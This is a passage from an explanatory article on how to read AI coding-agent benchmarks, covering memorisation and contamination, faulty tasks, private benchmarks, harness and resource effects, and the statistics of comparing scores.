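Prathifkumar and colleagues sum up the first column by saying that the models did almost 6 times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox, and about 3 times better than on SWE-rebench. Both ratios compare how well the models found files, not how many bugs they fixed.

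The ratios probably also exaggerate the difference. The two columns are close together on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that most of its fixes change a single file. They are far apart on the other sets, where a model probably had to name several files to count as successful. In the second column, which is less sensitive to this, the model does about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the other sets. When the researchers also supplied a list of the project's files, the advantage over one of the sets disappeared. Claude 3.5 then named at least one correct file for 84% of SWE-bench Verified issues and 87% of the January 2025 issues.

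The task isn't really impossible, either, because some issues mention a file, and a model that knows a project well can guess where a bug is likely to be. Prathifkumar and colleagues reply that such knowledge should help equally with other popular projects. But Django may be much better represented in training data than PostHog, one of the projects they drew from BeetleBox. A twofold difference is good evidence that the models know SWE-bench's projects unusually well, but weaker evidence that they remember its particular tasks.

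### How much memory adds to a score

A task created after a model's training data ends can't be in that data. Some benchmarks therefore date their tasks and keep adding new ones. SWE-rebench does this with GitHub issues. LiveCodeBench does it with coding problems collected in time-stamped windows, as Ganhotra (2026) describes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. An evaluator can compare a model's success rates on problems from before and after the model's training cutoff. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the earlier problems were contaminated, provided that the later ones are not harder.

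SWE-rebench's results from early 2026 show how much its difficulty can vary. AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in the January update. In February it led the ranking with 65.3% of 57 new tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. AI Productivity reports that the organisers had also replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on the amount of text in the model's context. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable, and a lower score on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified does not measure contamination.

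The tasks also don't stay new. Those in the February update date from January 2 to March 1, 2026, so a model whose training data extends into the summer may have seen all of them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues instead tried to make old tasks unfamiliar. Their software renames a project's files, classes and functions, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the issue, reorders the code and rewrites the part near the bug without changing how that code behaves. The bug and the hidden tests stay the same. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. They fell by 14.4 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming alone caused most of the drop for the first three models, and rewording the issue had almost no effect.

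The disguise might lower scores simply by making the code harder to work with. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. This suggests otherwise but doesn't settle the question. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same drop on the new tasks would be only four or five of its 19 successes, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

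The disguise also removes knowledge that a model can legitimately use. An engineer who has worked with Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. The 6 to 14 points therefore measure the benefit of both knowing the project and having seen the answer.

Wu, He and colleagues tried to separate the tasks that a model had probably seen from the rest. They first asked the model to complete distinctive snippets of a project's code, to test whether the project was in its training data. Then they checked whether the task's fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. For the top system in their comparison, TRAE with a Doubao-Seed model, this left 174 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks as probably unseen. The system's success rate was 78.8% on all 500 tasks and 74.7% on those 174.

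Not all of those 4 points are due to memory, because the 174 tasks are harder on average. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 14% of them, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. If the system had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3% on the 174. The harder mix explains about 2.5 points of the drop, which leaves 1.6 for memory. The effect of memory could be larger, since the method misses fixes that were in older copies of the code used for training but were later removed.

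The relative drop shrank from 42.5% for a model from 2023 to 5.2% for one from 2025. Memorization therefore probably added only a few points to the SWE-bench Verified scores of the strongest 2025 systems. It may add more for weaker models and on the hardest tasks. The top ten systems all lost more than a fifth of their success rate on the one-to-four-hour tasks, though only 25 of those tasks remained.

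### Remembering what a faulty task leaves out

Memorised information helps most on a task whose tests require something the instructions leave out. In django-14725, the tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task after reasoning that Django had perhaps added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. OpenAI traces this information to Django's release notes. So the model needed to have memorised only a public description of the fix, not the fix itself.

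Remembering the answer to a sound task changes the result only if the model couldn't have solved it otherwise, but on a task like this one, which requires an unstated name, even a very good model will usually fail without the memory. This can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 that require an unstated name. Model A solves 80% of the sound tasks and remembers the name in half of the others, scoring 64 + 10 = 74. Model B solves 90% of the sound tasks but remembers none of the names, so it scores 72. If the instructions included the missing names, B would pass most of the other 20 tasks and take the lead. Repairing faulty tasks therefore also reduces the advantage of having seen the answers.

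Scores can also exceed the maximum that seems possible given a benchmark's faulty tasks. The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, although OpenAI considers about 30% of the tasks faulty. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, they contributed 63 points to its score. The other 17 points must have come from faulty tasks, which means it passed more than half of them.

Recall is one explanation. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI noted beside the SWE-Bench Pro score in its April 2026 launch announcement for GPT-5.5 that labs have seen evidence of memorisation.

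The other explanation is that models can pass many faulty tasks without remembering anything. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers' most common complaint was weak tests, which accept incomplete solutions and affect 9.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and passed every task with weak tests would score 79.4% without any recall. Real models fail some sound tasks, so some of their passes must come from elsewhere, such as ambiguous instructions that the model happened to read as intended. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions of 27 tasks and retested them, and at least one system had already passed 9 of these before the repair.

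Those 9 passes could be due to memorisation, so they don't show which explanation is right. Some evidence favours the second, because when OpenAI ran its recall test on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI reported that result in February, about five months before it reported the 80.3%, so a later model may have memorised more.

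An outsider could investigate by searching the accepted solutions to faulty tasks for names or values that appear in neither the instruction nor the codebase. This requires a list of the faulty tasks, which OpenAI hasn't published.

### Fresh, original and held-out tasks

The simplest way to prevent contamination is to keep replacing the tasks. But a monthly batch of about 50 tasks is small, and the tasks come from issues and pull requests, the same kind of material that caused many mismatches between instructions and tests in SWE-bench.

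Original tasks avoid both the public fix and, if the builders are careful, the mismatches. OpenAI has called for more privately written benchmarks but admits that they take a lot of resources. Some tasks are only partly original. For *SWE Atlas*, experts wrote new instructions, but the reference code was already public. ExpertCrowd-SWE has new instructions and solutions, but its tasks are set in 87 open-source projects that may be well represented in models' training data. Once anyone publishes an original task with its solution, later models can train on it.

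That is the argument for held-out tasks, which the builder keeps private. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) takes this furthest, with a benchmark whose codebases are also private. Specific Labs licensed them from businesses, so neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. The best of eight systems, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8% of the tasks.

Outsiders can't check that number. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so a single task that rejected every correct solution would lower each system's score by up to 10 points without anyone outside the company knowing. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro by reading the tasks and tests. A private benchmark may have just as many faults, but its users can't read the tasks and tests to find them.

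Trust is harder still when the company that keeps the tasks secret also sells one of the models. Ganhotra gives three examples from 2026:

- OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for competitors and no information about what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them.
- Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on an internal coding evaluation, with only its own previous model for comparison.
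- The maker of the coding tool Cursor announced its model Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench.

Such a benchmark can favour a company's own model even if nobody cheats, because the company's engineers will notice and fix the tasks that their model fails unfairly but have less reason to study other models' failures.

ExpertCrowd-SWE compromises by releasing 24 of its 100 tasks, with their graders and results, and holding out the other 76. If the 24 were picked at random, outsiders can learn a good deal about the rest from them. For example, if ten of the 100 tasks were faulty, the public set would contain none of them only about 6% of the time. So if careful reviewers found no faults in the 24, a fault rate of 10% or more would be unlikely. The split can also reveal contamination. If a future model improves much more on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, it has probably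 trained on the public ones.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should publish a score without an audit trail, in an article accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The trail would accompany the score and cover:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and what they removed;
- which names and other details the tests require without saying so;
- what the builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains;
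- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra wants the same rules to apply to companies' internal benchmarks. The second score would be especially useful. If two models are 5 points apart on the full benchmark but score the same on the cleaner part, a buyer has reason to doubt the 5-point gap.

However, a public audit can itself contaminate a benchmark. Listing details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit gives hints for the tasks where memory matters most. OpenAI's report on SWE-bench Verified includes the function name that pylint-4551's tests import and the complete fixes for other tasks, and a model trained on that page could use them. Dan and colleagues released 5,778 full records of attempts at SWE-Bench Pro V2, most of them successful. Other researchers can use these records to check the work, but the release also made thousands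 of accepted solutions public.

OpenAI recommends putting such material behind a password and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers find a document and leave it out of training. Canary strings work only if every developer filters for them.

Auditors can publish much of an audit without giving answers away. A list naming each faulty task and its type of fault would let anyone recompute a score without those tasks, and would reveal almost nothing about the solutions. Auditors could share the missing names and values with independent reviewers who agree to keep them private.

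Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn in *Auditing the Audit* that audits are fragile and can produce misleading conclusions when they alter a benchmark's tasks to see what it measures. The disguised version of SWE-bench Verified is such an audit, and its estimate of 6 to 14 points depends on how the software renamed and rewrote the code. A useful audit trail would therefore describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

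## Deciding whether a gap between two systems is real

On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The benchmark has 132 tasks, so the gap of 2.7 points is worth fewer than four of them. Opus 5.5 may really be better at this kind of work, but a more generous memory limit or a lucky selection of tasks could produce a gap of that size too. Four steps help to decide:

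1. Check that both systems ran under the same conditions, or estimate how much the differences could matter.
2. Calculate how far chance could have moved each score.
3. Compare the two systems' results task by task.
4. Rank only the systems that this comparison separates.

### How much the harness moves a score

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, each under three harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single tool for running commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and don't limit how long a single command can run.

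| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The choice of harness hardly affects the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, though it can affect the cost of running them. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent. Inkling, however, scores 7.5 points lower under Pi than under OpenCode.

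Across all these runs, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. These percentages are small because they describe single attempts, where luck matters far more than the model or the harness. Averaging over 642 tasks removes most of the luck, so the harness still matters when comparing average scores. Those averages ranged from 88.5% for Inkling to 97.1% for Kimi K3 across models, and from 92.2% for Pi to 95.2% for OpenCode across harnesses. Adding 3 points to every score under Pi would not correct for the harness, since GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher with Pi than with any other harness.

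Some harness effects are accidental. Pi and OpenCode gave the models a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, a model rebuilt part of a project with the wrong version, and the grader crashed. Kimi K3 lost five tasks this way under Pi and two under OpenCode, so the mismatch may account for three of the 11 tasks that separate its scores under those harnesses.

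A comparison can defensibly use one harness for every model or each developer's own. A shared harness isolates the model better, although it may suit one model more than the others. Developers' own harnesses come closer to what customers get, but then the comparison is between products. On the main leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro V2, most Claude models run in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, their developers' own tools, while the open-weight models run in mini-swe-agent. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran every model on ExpertCrowd-SWE through one platform but gave each the kind of tools its developer provides. They acknowledge that part of a gap between models could come from the tools, and plan to repeat the runs with one shared tool.

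### Memory and time limits

Two runs with the same model and harness can still differ in the computing resources available to them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran one Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

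With the limits strictly enforced, 5.8% of attempts crashed because of the infrastructure, often when a program briefly used too much memory. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1% but changed the success rate by no more than chance would, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further increased the success rate by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before.

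A memory limit can help decide which of two models scores higher. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for instance, some models begin by installing many data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the installation fails before the model has written any code of its own. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, and giving them five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It advises scepticism about any gap below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. The 2.7-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is below that threshold, although the threshold is a rule of thumb based largely on one benchmark and one company's models.

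A time limit can account for some or all of the gap between two systems. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GPT-6 Astra solved 622 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 609. Each attempt had 50 minutes, after which the grader took whatever patch existed. Gemini reached the limit 78 times and still passed in 65 of those cases. If it had solved the other 13 with more time, the two models would have tied. It probably wouldn't have solved them all, but anyone who publishes a ranking that depends on a time limit should disclose that it does.

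Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that left the results unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and frontier models rarely run out of time. If the first digit of the version number changes, evaluators must run every model again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade old attempts, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid.

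### Launch tables that combine several experiments

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table that compares the model with its competitors. The table looks like the result of one experiment but often isn't. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the numbers in four such tables from one week in September. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original coding tasks, the companies reported these scores for their new models:

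| Model | Company | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

The four figures come from separate launches, with partly undisclosed and sometimes different setups, so they don't establish that Meta had the best coding model or that Anthropic was well behind. Google and Meta both state that they took competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's table also appears to reuse figures from Anthropic's, since several blocks of numbers are identical in both.

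Marie does not object to quoting a published score if the conditions match. But a company can run its new model in the latest harness at the highest effort, after trying many configurations, and compare the result with an older or lower-effort score for a competitor.

The same model can also get very different scores in different tables. Anthropic's table gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 26.9% on AutomationBench, but Meta's gives it 50.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two figures are 19.6% and 46.7%. Both tables put Opus 5 ahead, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's. Comparing Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 with Meta's figure for Sol would instead put Sol ahead by 19.8 points.

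### Reporting each model at its best effort

Cognition reports each model's FrontierCode 2.0 score at its best reasoning effort. Lu and colleagues did the same for the first version, reporting the highest of each model's five-run averages.

The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose a model has the same true score at every setting, and the average of five runs typically misses it by 1 point. The highest of these averages will then exceed the true score by an expected 0.6 points or so with two settings, about 0.8 with three and about 1.2 with five. A model with five settings therefore gets an advantage of about 0.6 points over an equally good model with two.

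The bias shrinks if one setting is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has little effect on which setting scores highest. Such clear differences seem to be common. Digital Applied reports that the Claude Fable 5 family rose from 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort on the hardest 50 tasks of FrontierCode's first version. In such a case, the headline score fairly measures the top setting, though a customer who pays for low effort will get a much lower success rate.

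In a Hacker News thread that streamer45 started, a reader asked whether FrontierCode's method had this bias. Someone who appears to work on the benchmark replied that internal checks had found no meaningful effect on the ranking, but gave no figures. The claim is plausible, since a bias of about half a point would rarely change the models' order. Cognition could remove the doubt by using some of the runs to choose each model's effort level and reporting the average score from the rest.

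The two systems may differ in harness as well as effort. Epoch AI notes that models on FrontierCode 1.1 ran in Claude Code, Codex, mini-swe-agent or Cognition's own Devin.

### The standard error of a score

Even with identical setups, a score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a sample from a much larger population of possible tasks, so the score estimates how the system would do on the whole population. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value.

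Let *sᵢ* be a system's score on task *i*, between 0 and 1, and let σ² be the variance of these scores across the population. If the *n* tasks are independent draws, the variance of their sum is *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides the variance by *n*², which leaves σ²/*n*. The standard error of the mean is the square root of this:

SE = σ/√*n*.

A benchmark's users often don't know σ, but they can put a ceiling on it. The variance is the mean of *s*² minus the square of the mean, *p*². For a number between 0 and 1, *s*² is never larger than *s*, so the mean of *s*² is at most *p*. That gives σ² ≤ *p* − *p*² and

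SE ≤ √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The ceiling on the standard error is exact when every task score is either 0 or 1. For Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, the ceiling is √(0.455 × 0.545/132) = 0.043, or 4.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 45.5% score, so it could be as wide as 37% to 54%.

GPT-6 Astra's standard error is also at most 4.3 points. The variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of the gap is √(4.3² + 4.3²) = 6.1 points. The observed gap of 2.7 points is less than half of that. Its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +15 points, so GPT-6 Astra could easily be the better system.

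The real standard errors are probably smaller than the ceiling, because Cognition averages several runs per task and gives partial credit. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, which also does both, the standard error for Opus 5.5 is 2.4 points, about half the ceiling of 4.7. If the ratio were the same on FrontierCode 2.0, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.1 points, which is still larger than the gap. The standard error could also be larger than the formula suggests, because Cognition took several tasks from some projects. A model that does well on one task in a codebase may do well on the next, so 132 tasks provide less information than 132 independent ones would.

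The simple interval stops working for pass/fail results near 0% or 100%, or for small benchmarks. If a system solves all ten tasks in a benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. Dan and colleagues instead use the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates compatible with the observed result. For ten successes out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. For Claude Opus 5's 638 successes out of 642, it runs from 98.4% to 99.8%, while the simple formula gives 98.8% to 100.0%.

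### Why repeated runs cannot replace tasks

Repeating a benchmark reduces one kind of luck, the variation between runs of the same system. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at "temperature 0", a setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next word. The gap between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so a 2- or 3-point improvement measured with one run per system could easily be luck.

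Repeats cannot remove the luck in the choice of tasks, however. Write *T* for the variance between tasks in a system's long-run score, and *R* for the variance between runs of the same task. With *n* tasks and *r* runs of each, the standard error is

√((*T* + *R*/*r*)/*n*).

More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. Suppose *R* is twice *T*, which is roughly the ratio of run-to-run variation to task variation in the harness study. (That study's run-to-run share is somewhat inflated, because each system attempted each task once and the figure therefore includes tasks that suit one model better than another.) Starting from FrontierCode 2.0's ceiling of 4.3 points, the standard error would change as follows:

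| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 132 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 132 | Unlimited | 2.5 |
| 660 | 1 | 1.9 |

Running 660 tasks once takes as many attempts as running 132 tasks five times, but it gives a much more precise score. Benchmark builders still prefer to repeat tasks because another run costs a few dollars, while adding a FrontierCode task takes a maintainer a week of work.

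Real-SWE, the private benchmark from Specific Labs, is an extreme case because its 640 graded attempts cover only ten tasks, each attempted eight times by each of eight systems. Claude Fable 5.1's 38.8% is 31 successes in 80 attempts. If all ten tasks were equally hard for the model, the 80 attempts would be as informative as one attempt at each of 80 tasks, and the standard error would be 5.4 points. If the model solved each task either every time or never, the repeats would add no information and the standard error would be about 15 points. With only ten tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval also rises from 1.96 to 2.26, so the interval is between ±12 and ±35 points.

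When a leaderboard gives error bars, a reader should check what kind they are. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, intervals that reflect only run-to-run variation are between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points, while intervals that reflect the choice of tasks are between ±3.3 and ±5.5. The narrower intervals estimate how much the scores would change if somebody ran the same 100 tasks again. A customer who will use a system on other tasks needs the wider ones.

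### Comparing task by task

Two systems on the same benchmark face the same tasks, so a batch of unusually hard tasks lowers both scores and leaves the gap largely unchanged. The calculation that gave 6.1 points ignores this. A paired comparison takes the difference between the systems on each task and computes the standard error of the average difference. This is equivalent to

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B),

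where *r* is now the correlation between the two systems' task scores. The more they find the same tasks hard, the more precise the comparison.

On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 63.7%, a gap of 3.6 points. Their standard errors are 2.4 and 2.8 points, which would give the gap a standard error of 3.7 points if the two systems' results were independent. But their results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.42, which lowers the gap's standard error to 2.8 points. The 95% interval is then 3.6 ± 5.5 points, which includes zero. Vrdoljak and colleagues obtained nearly the same range, −1.4 to +9.7, by drawing 2,000 new sets of 100 tasks from the original ones and recomputing the gap for each.

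They also asked how often chance alone would produce such a gap. If the models were equally good, it would not matter which model's name was on which score for any task. They therefore swapped the names on randomly chosen tasks, recomputed the gap and repeated this 20,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, and by convention a gap is statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. For these two models, the *p*-value was 0.20 after adjusting for testing several pairs.

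Pairing can also reveal a difference between two models whose separate intervals overlap. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 ± 4.3, so their intervals overlap. But the paired interval for the gap runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero, so Fable 5.1's lead is probably real.

When tasks are graded pass/fail, evidence of a gap between two systems comes only from the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. In the harness study, Kimi K3 solved 6 tasks only under Pi and 17 only under OpenCode. If the harnesses were equally good, each of these 23 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the 3% suggests, because it was one of six comparisons for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If the harness made no difference and the six tests were independent, at least one would come out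 below 5% about a quarter of the time. The evidence is much stronger for Inkling, which solved 66 tasks only under OpenCode and 18 only under Pi. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand times.

Counting wins can lead to a different conclusion than comparing averages. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Qwen 3.8 Max beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks and lost on 32, a split very unlikely to arise by chance. Yet Qwen's average score was only 1.0 point higher, with an interval from −2.2 to +3.5, because DeepSeek won by larger margins. Qwen usually gets a little further on a task, but someone who cares about total work done has no reason to prefer it.

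On FrontierCode 2.0, the 2.7-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would probably not be significant even in a paired comparison. If the standard errors are at their upper bound, the two models' task scores would need a correlation of about 0.95 to make the gap significant. If the standard errors are half that size, the correlation would need to be about 0.8, still far above the models' correlation of 0.42 on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

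### Turning the comparisons into a ranking

A ranking consistent with these results puts systems into groups. Vrdoljak and colleagues find four groups among their seven models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra share the top group, Fable 5.1 is alone in the second and Gemini 3.8 Flash is alone in the third. The bottom group consists of Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max.

On FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra again form the top group among the eight models that Cognition compares directly. GPT-6 Astra leads Grok 4.7 by 14.2 points, or 2.4 standard errors even in the most pessimistic unpaired calculation. The next four models, from Grok 4.7 at 28.6% to Cognition's SWE-2 at 23.9%, are too close together to rank. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 49.1%, which is 3.6 points above Opus 5.5, but that gap is also too small to rank the two in an unpaired comparison.

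A gap that isn't significant may still be real. A benchmark like FrontierCode 2.0 would need about 1,500 tasks to have a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points if the standard errors are at their ceiling, or about 380 if they are half as large. Both figures assume the correlation of 0.42. Until such a benchmark exists, Opus 5.5 remains the better guess for the stronger system, and it also came first on ExpertCrowd-SWE. But it would be reasonable to choose between the two on price or speed.

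A statistically significant gap can still come from mismatched test conditions, which error bars don't account for. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, counting runs that hit a limit as zeros instead of discarding them would have erased nearly all of Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra, which had no such runs.

### Equal scores from different strengths

Two systems with the same score may be good at different things. On 14 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks, the average scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 40 points or more, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. Each average covers five runs, so differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

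The two models also differ in consistency and speed:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Average of the best run out of five | 80.9% | 71.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |
| Median steps per run | 160 | 33 |
| Median time per run, including grading | 80 minutes | 36 minutes |

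The headline scores don't show which system would suit a particular team. Opus 5.5 would be better for a team that can make several attempts and check them, but a team that has to rely on a single attempt has some reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra, which varies less from run to run and takes less than half the time.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each completed 43 of 61 tasks (70.5%). Together they completed 51 different tasks, so they did not all fail the same ones. All the models ran in the same harness, Claude Code. In each task, a simulated user starts with a rough request, adds requirements over several stages and reports faults in the work so far. The model has up to two chances per stage to correct its mistakes, and the final program must do everything the user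 asked for.

That total of 51 is weaker evidence of different abilities than it seems, because each model attempted each task only once under these conditions. A single model might always solve 34 of the tasks, never solve 9, and have an even chance of solving each of the other 18. It would solve 43 tasks in an average run, and four runs together would cover about 51, so four copies of the same model could produce the published result.

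How the models failed is more informative. Feng and colleagues assigned a main cause to each failure. Of each model's 18 failures, GPT-5.6 Sol had 6 from programs that did not build or crashed when run, Kimi K3 had 1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had none. The DeepSeek model's programs ran, but broke older ways of calling the software, missed timing limits or returned results in the wrong form. With so few failures, some of this could be chance too, and the difference between Sol and Kimi K3 is not statistically significant.

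The two DeepSeek models also both scored 43, but with different strengths. Given a bug report, V4 Flash fully fixed the bug about twice as often as V4.1 Flash, but V4.1 Flash was better at adding features without breaking existing ones. A user who checks every version might prefer V4 Flash, while one who mostly adds features without retesting the old ones might prefer V4.1 Flash.

The tie itself depends on how the user works. When the models received all the requirements at the start and no reports of faults, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 26, Kimi K3 24 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 23. Sol's nine-task lead over V4 Flash is about 1.7 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, so it needs a task-by-task check before anyone relies on it.

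## Reading a benchmark whose top scores are near the maximum

People usually call a benchmark saturated when its top scores sit close together and have almost stopped rising. There are three possible reasons, and they lead to different conclusions about the models:

| Why the top scores are close | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Models solve nearly every sound task | SWE-Bench Pro V2, top score 99.4% | Models can do this kind of task, and ranking the best ones takes harder tasks |
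| Faulty tasks hold every score below 100% | SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, top score 80.9% | Many of the remaining failures say little about the models |
| Models are similar, but much of the work is still beyond them | FrontierCode 2.0, top three scores 42.8% to 49.1% | A better model could still pull far ahead |

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark "saturated" only if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. If they are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has "stagnated". The distinction is useful but hard to apply, because finding the ceiling requires auditing the tasks. The paper uses the highest score so far as a stand-in, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. The paper's index therefore measures only how close together the top five scores are.

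The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 for a five-way tie and approaches 0 as the scores spread out. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which is highly saturated by this measure.

That count depends heavily on the number of tasks used to calculate the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of each benchmark's real number of tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, this means 25 tasks instead of 642, which gives an index of 0.47, or "moderate". With all 642 tasks the index would be practically zero, and with a single task, the opposite extreme they tested, it would be 0.97. Switching to either extreme moved more than three quarters of the 60 benchmarks into a different one of the five saturation bands. The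 order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one saturated.

### The plateau on SWE-bench Verified

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, after large gains in earlier years. OpenAI suspected that the tasks, rather than a limit on the models' ability, were causing the slowdown, and its audit found 82 faulty tasks among the 500.

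Out of 500 tasks, a system that scores 74.9% fails about 125, and one that scores 80.9% fails about 96. If both fail all 82 faulty tasks, the first fails about 43 sound tasks and the second about 14, a drop of two-thirds. The plateau in scores would then hide rapid progress towards a ceiling of 83.6% (418 tasks).

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The audit doesn't rule out better coding ability as the explanation, since there were enough unsolved sound tasks to account for all six points. But models do pass some of the faulty tasks, partly from memory, so the gain probably reflects both ability and exposure. Any score above 83.6% must include passes on tasks that OpenAI judged faulty, so the points above that level are especially doubtful evidence of ability.

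Results on individual tasks can narrow down the cause of a plateau even without a full audit. Each V2 task has been solved by at least one frontier system, so none is impossible. If all strong systems fail the same tasks, those tasks are either faulty or very hard, and an engineer has to read them to find out which. If each system fails different tasks, many of the failures are probably slips that would not recur on a second run.

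### Why percentage points mislead near the top

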